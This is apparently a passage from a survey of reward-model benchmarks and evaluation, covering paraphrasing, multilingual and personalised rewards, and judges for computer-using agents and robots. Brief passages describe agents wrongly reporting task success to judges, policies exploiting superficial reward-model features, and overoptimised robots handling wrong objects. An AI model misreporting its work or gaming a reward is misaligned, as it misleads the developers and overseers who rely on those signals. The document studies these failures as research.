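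Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, and fine-tuned a policy on the answers it picked. An automated judge preferred the results from the consistent model in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was the same Llama model that had written the training paraphrases, so the consistent model may have benefited from scoring similar phrasing highly. The experiment used ordinary prompts, so it does not show whether the fine-tuned policy performs better on unusual wording.

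*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same altered texts to compare training methods on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. *Personalized RewardBench* used a language model to reword the answers but not the prompts, which changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points. However, the accuracies before paraphrasing differ from the study's main results by up to 6.5 points, so the comparison may not be exact.

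### Testing reward models where they disagree

A benchmark with fixed pairs can miss the cases that best separate two reward models. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched for those cases directly. They rewrote prompts from six public benchmarks, sampled 1,000 of them and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored the answers. For every two reward models, A and B, the team looked for pairs of answers with the largest value of

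disagreement = |(A(first) − A(second)) − (B(first) − B(second))|

Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answer was better in each of the top ten pairs for each of the 45 combinations. Its choices matched the majority view of three human researchers on 94.5% of 200 sampled pairs.

The resulting order differs greatly from that of RewardBench 2. The table lists the six models whose RewardBench 2 scores appear in earlier sections.

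| Reward model | Agreement with the judge | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% | 75.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 76.7 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 48.3% | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | 78.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 84.1 |

The model with the highest RewardBench 2 score ranked last of the ten. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.54, but with only six models this can't be distinguished from zero.

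The agreement rates measure how often a reward model matches the judge when it and another reward model choose opposite answers. Exactly one of the two matches the judge each time, so the ten rates average almost exactly 50%. Such disagreements may be rare, so a rate of 24.9% does not mean that the model is wrong three quarters of the time on ordinary prompts.

The selection method may also favour some models. Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, so a single extreme score squeezes that model's other scores together. The largest disagreements are then mostly cases where the opposing model has a strong preference, and strong preferences are more likely to be right.

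Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first in the new ranking, but in the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the policy trained with it did no better in human votes than the untrained one. The new ranking is therefore good evidence that benchmark rankings change easily, but weak evidence about which reward model to use.

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 disputed pairs and report that its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8 to 59.9. But the scores they list for the six domains average 58.0 after fine-tuning, which would make the gain 1.2 points.

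### Other languages

Developers collect most preference data in English. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) extends RewardBench to 23 other languages. The reward models were significantly less accurate in these languages than in English, and their preferences could change substantially when the same pair of responses appeared in another language. Accuracy was higher in languages with plenty of training text and when the benchmark's translations were better, so poor translation may explain some of the gap.

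A less accurate reward model can still improve a policy in another language. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on preferences in one language and applied them to policies in another, for summarisation and open-ended conversation. At best, human judges preferred the resulting answers to the original policy's in 70% of comparisons or slightly more.

A reward model from a different language sometimes produced a better policy than one from the policy's own language. This may be because a reward model trained on English preferences, for example, has not learned the superficial features that happened to be common in winning German answers, so a German policy cannot exploit them. The 70% is a win rate over policies with no preference training, so it shows that much of the benefit transfers but not how much is lost.

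### Individual users

Most reward models learn what labellers prefer on average, which may not be what a particular user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* tests this with 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle, and society, each from a different user and with criteria describing what that user wanted from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to each question that followed the criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave the answers that followed the criteria about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting them, and the others about 1.5.

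Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate judge, at 72.4% to 75.9% depending on the topic. The best ordinary reward model, InternLM2-7B, reached 66.0% to 75.0%. The models saw only the question and the answers, so their accuracy measures how far individual preferences overlap with general ones. When Gemini also received the user's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

The pairs do not completely isolate personal preference. Raters also found the rejected answers less helpful (4.3 to 4.6) than the chosen ones (4.9 to 5.0). After training on similar pairs, a simple classifier that used only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" identified the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. Several reward models did little better.

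Adding a user's past questions directly to the prompt lowered accuracy, since ordinary reward models are not trained to use such material. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when another model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria.

The study also tested whether these accuracies predict a policy's performance. It used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, and then to train that language model with PPO. An automated judge scored the results from 0 to 1 against each user's criteria. The policy scored 0.136 before either procedure.

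| Reward model | Average accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The rank correlation with accuracy is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older sets of personalised preferences. But with only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The researchers point out that each accuracy is based on hundreds of pairs and is precise to about 3 points. That precision does not make up for having so few models to compare.

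InternLM2-1.8B produced the second-best policy, but a developer relying on the benchmark would have rejected it because it scored barely better than chance. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.70 and 0.90, though there is no good reason to exclude it.

Best-of-16 improved on the original policy with every reward model, but PPO made the policy worse with two of them. The gains also varied widely by topic. With Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised the score on lifestyle questions from 0.148 to 0.361 but lowered it on questions about society from 0.138 to 0.022. The researchers ran PPO without a KL penalty, so overoptimisation may explain these declines, and a larger policy trained with a penalty might behave differently.

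### Agents that use a computer

Some reward models judge a whole course of action instead of a written answer. When an agent operates a computer, the reward model uses a record of the agent's screenshots, actions and reasoning to decide whether it completed its task. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 such records from websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android phones. Three people labelled each record, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The team then tested 27 vision-language models, which read images as well as text, as judges.

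They also selected a hard set of 284 records, mostly ones that had divided the human labellers. About 70% of these are failures.

| Judge | Accuracy, all records | Accuracy, hard set | Successes recognised, hard set | Failures caught, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8% | 59.5% | 81.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7% | 39.4% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
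| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 60.2% | 66.3% | 57.6% |

A judge that answered "fail" every time would also score 69.7% on the hard set, without recognising any successes. Most judges erred in the opposite direction, and the most common mistake for each of them was accepting an unfinished task.

The likely cause is that judges rely on the agent's account of what it did. Changing which screenshots the judges saw moved accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the agent's written reasoning and actions lowered it by 7.2 points on average. An agent that wrongly says it succeeded can therefore mislead the judges.

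For training, a developer needs to know how many of the accepted runs really succeeded. If the agent succeeds on a share p of its tasks, and the judge recognises a share s of successes and catches a share f of failures, then

share of accepted runs that succeeded = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)(1 − f))

As a judge, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly identified 91.1% of successes and 88.9% of failures across all records, but it is much less useful for a weak agent or a hard set of tasks. When the agent succeeds 43% of the time, as in this dataset, about 86% of the runs the judge accepts are real successes. If the agent succeeded only 10% of the time, that figure would be about 48%, and training would reward more failures than successes.

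Sun and colleagues created OS-Shepherd-9B by further training Qwen3.5-9B on nearly 100,000 verdicts on which several strong judges agreed. The improvement carried over to three older benchmarks whose tasks the model had not seen. It was among the best open judges on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, and close to the leading commercial judges on WebArena. Using it to provide the 51,200 verdicts for a modest training run would cost about $68, compared with about $4,000 for Claude Opus 4.8.

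How often judges agreed with the older benchmarks' own checking programs depended more on the platform than on which judge was used. The best judges agreed with the programs nearly 90% of the time on phones and within about 6 points of that on the web, but they fell well short on desktop computers. Faults in the checking programs may explain some of the shortfall. These results measure the accuracy of the judges' verdicts and do not show how much an agent would improve by training on those verdicts.

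### Robots

Judging a robot from video is even harder because progress can reverse. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 methods and tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Human annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved or undone.

When comparing finished attempts at a task, the best evaluators gave their highest final score to the most complete attempt in at least three quarters of cases, while a random choice would have picked it in less than half. That is accurate enough to select good examples for training, much as best-of-n selects answers.

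To reward a robot at each moment, an evaluator must also notice setbacks, and none did so reliably. The table gives the share of changes in the task's true state that an evaluator classified correctly from a single camera view. The last row is calculated from the other results.

| Evaluator | Progress recognised | Setbacks recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two moments | 92.0% | 35.5% | 86.5% |
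| VLAC-Cut-30B | 91.6% | 26.8% | 85.3% |
| Robometer-4B | 87.1% | 26.3% | 81.2% |
| RoboReward-4B | 26.3% | 4.4% | 24.1% |
| Always answering "progress" | 100% | 0% | about 90% |

No evaluator in the study was more accurate overall than one that always answered "progress". In one video, a robot returning books to a shelf knocked the shelf over, and only five of nine evaluators lowered their scores. Evaluators often failed to notice when an object was put in the wrong place, because putting something down looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction. When the video did not show the important part of the scene, no evaluator could report that it lacked the evidence to judge.

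RoboReward-4B has the worst results in the table, but complete successes were about twice as common as usual among the 10% of attempts to which it gave the highest final scores. An evaluator can be useful for choosing among finished attempts even if it is a poor source of moment-by-moment rewards.

Liang and colleagues cite mixed training results from other studies. In one, CriticHack, optimising a policy against a fixed reward model raised both the success rate and the rate at which the robot handled the wrong object. Both rates can rise if the robot previously failed by achieving nothing. In another, using a badly matched evaluator to choose a policy's actions cut its simulated success to under a fifth on instructions designed to cause failures.

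### Generalisation and variety in trained policies

Even with an accurate reward model, a policy may learn habits that help only on its training prompts. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on summarisation and instruction following. RLHF generalised better to new inputs, and its advantage tended to grow as the inputs became less like the training data. This fits the earlier result of Stiennon and colleagues, whose policy was trained on Reddit posts and kept its lead over supervised fine-tuning when summarising news.

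RLHF also made the policy's answers much less varied. The formula behind DPO suggests why. Suppose a policy gives ten different answers with equal probability, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 points above the rest. With a penalty strength β of 0.05, the best policy under that formula multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 10% to 45%. A lead of 0.2 points raises it to 86%. A small difference in score can therefore make nine nearly as good answers much less likely. This matters a great deal to a user who wants ten ideas for a story, though little when a question has one right answer.

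Later experiments did not always find better generalisation. In the study by Lai and colleagues, the best policy improved only at conversation and at following general instructions. Malik and colleagues found much smaller gains from PPO when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy.
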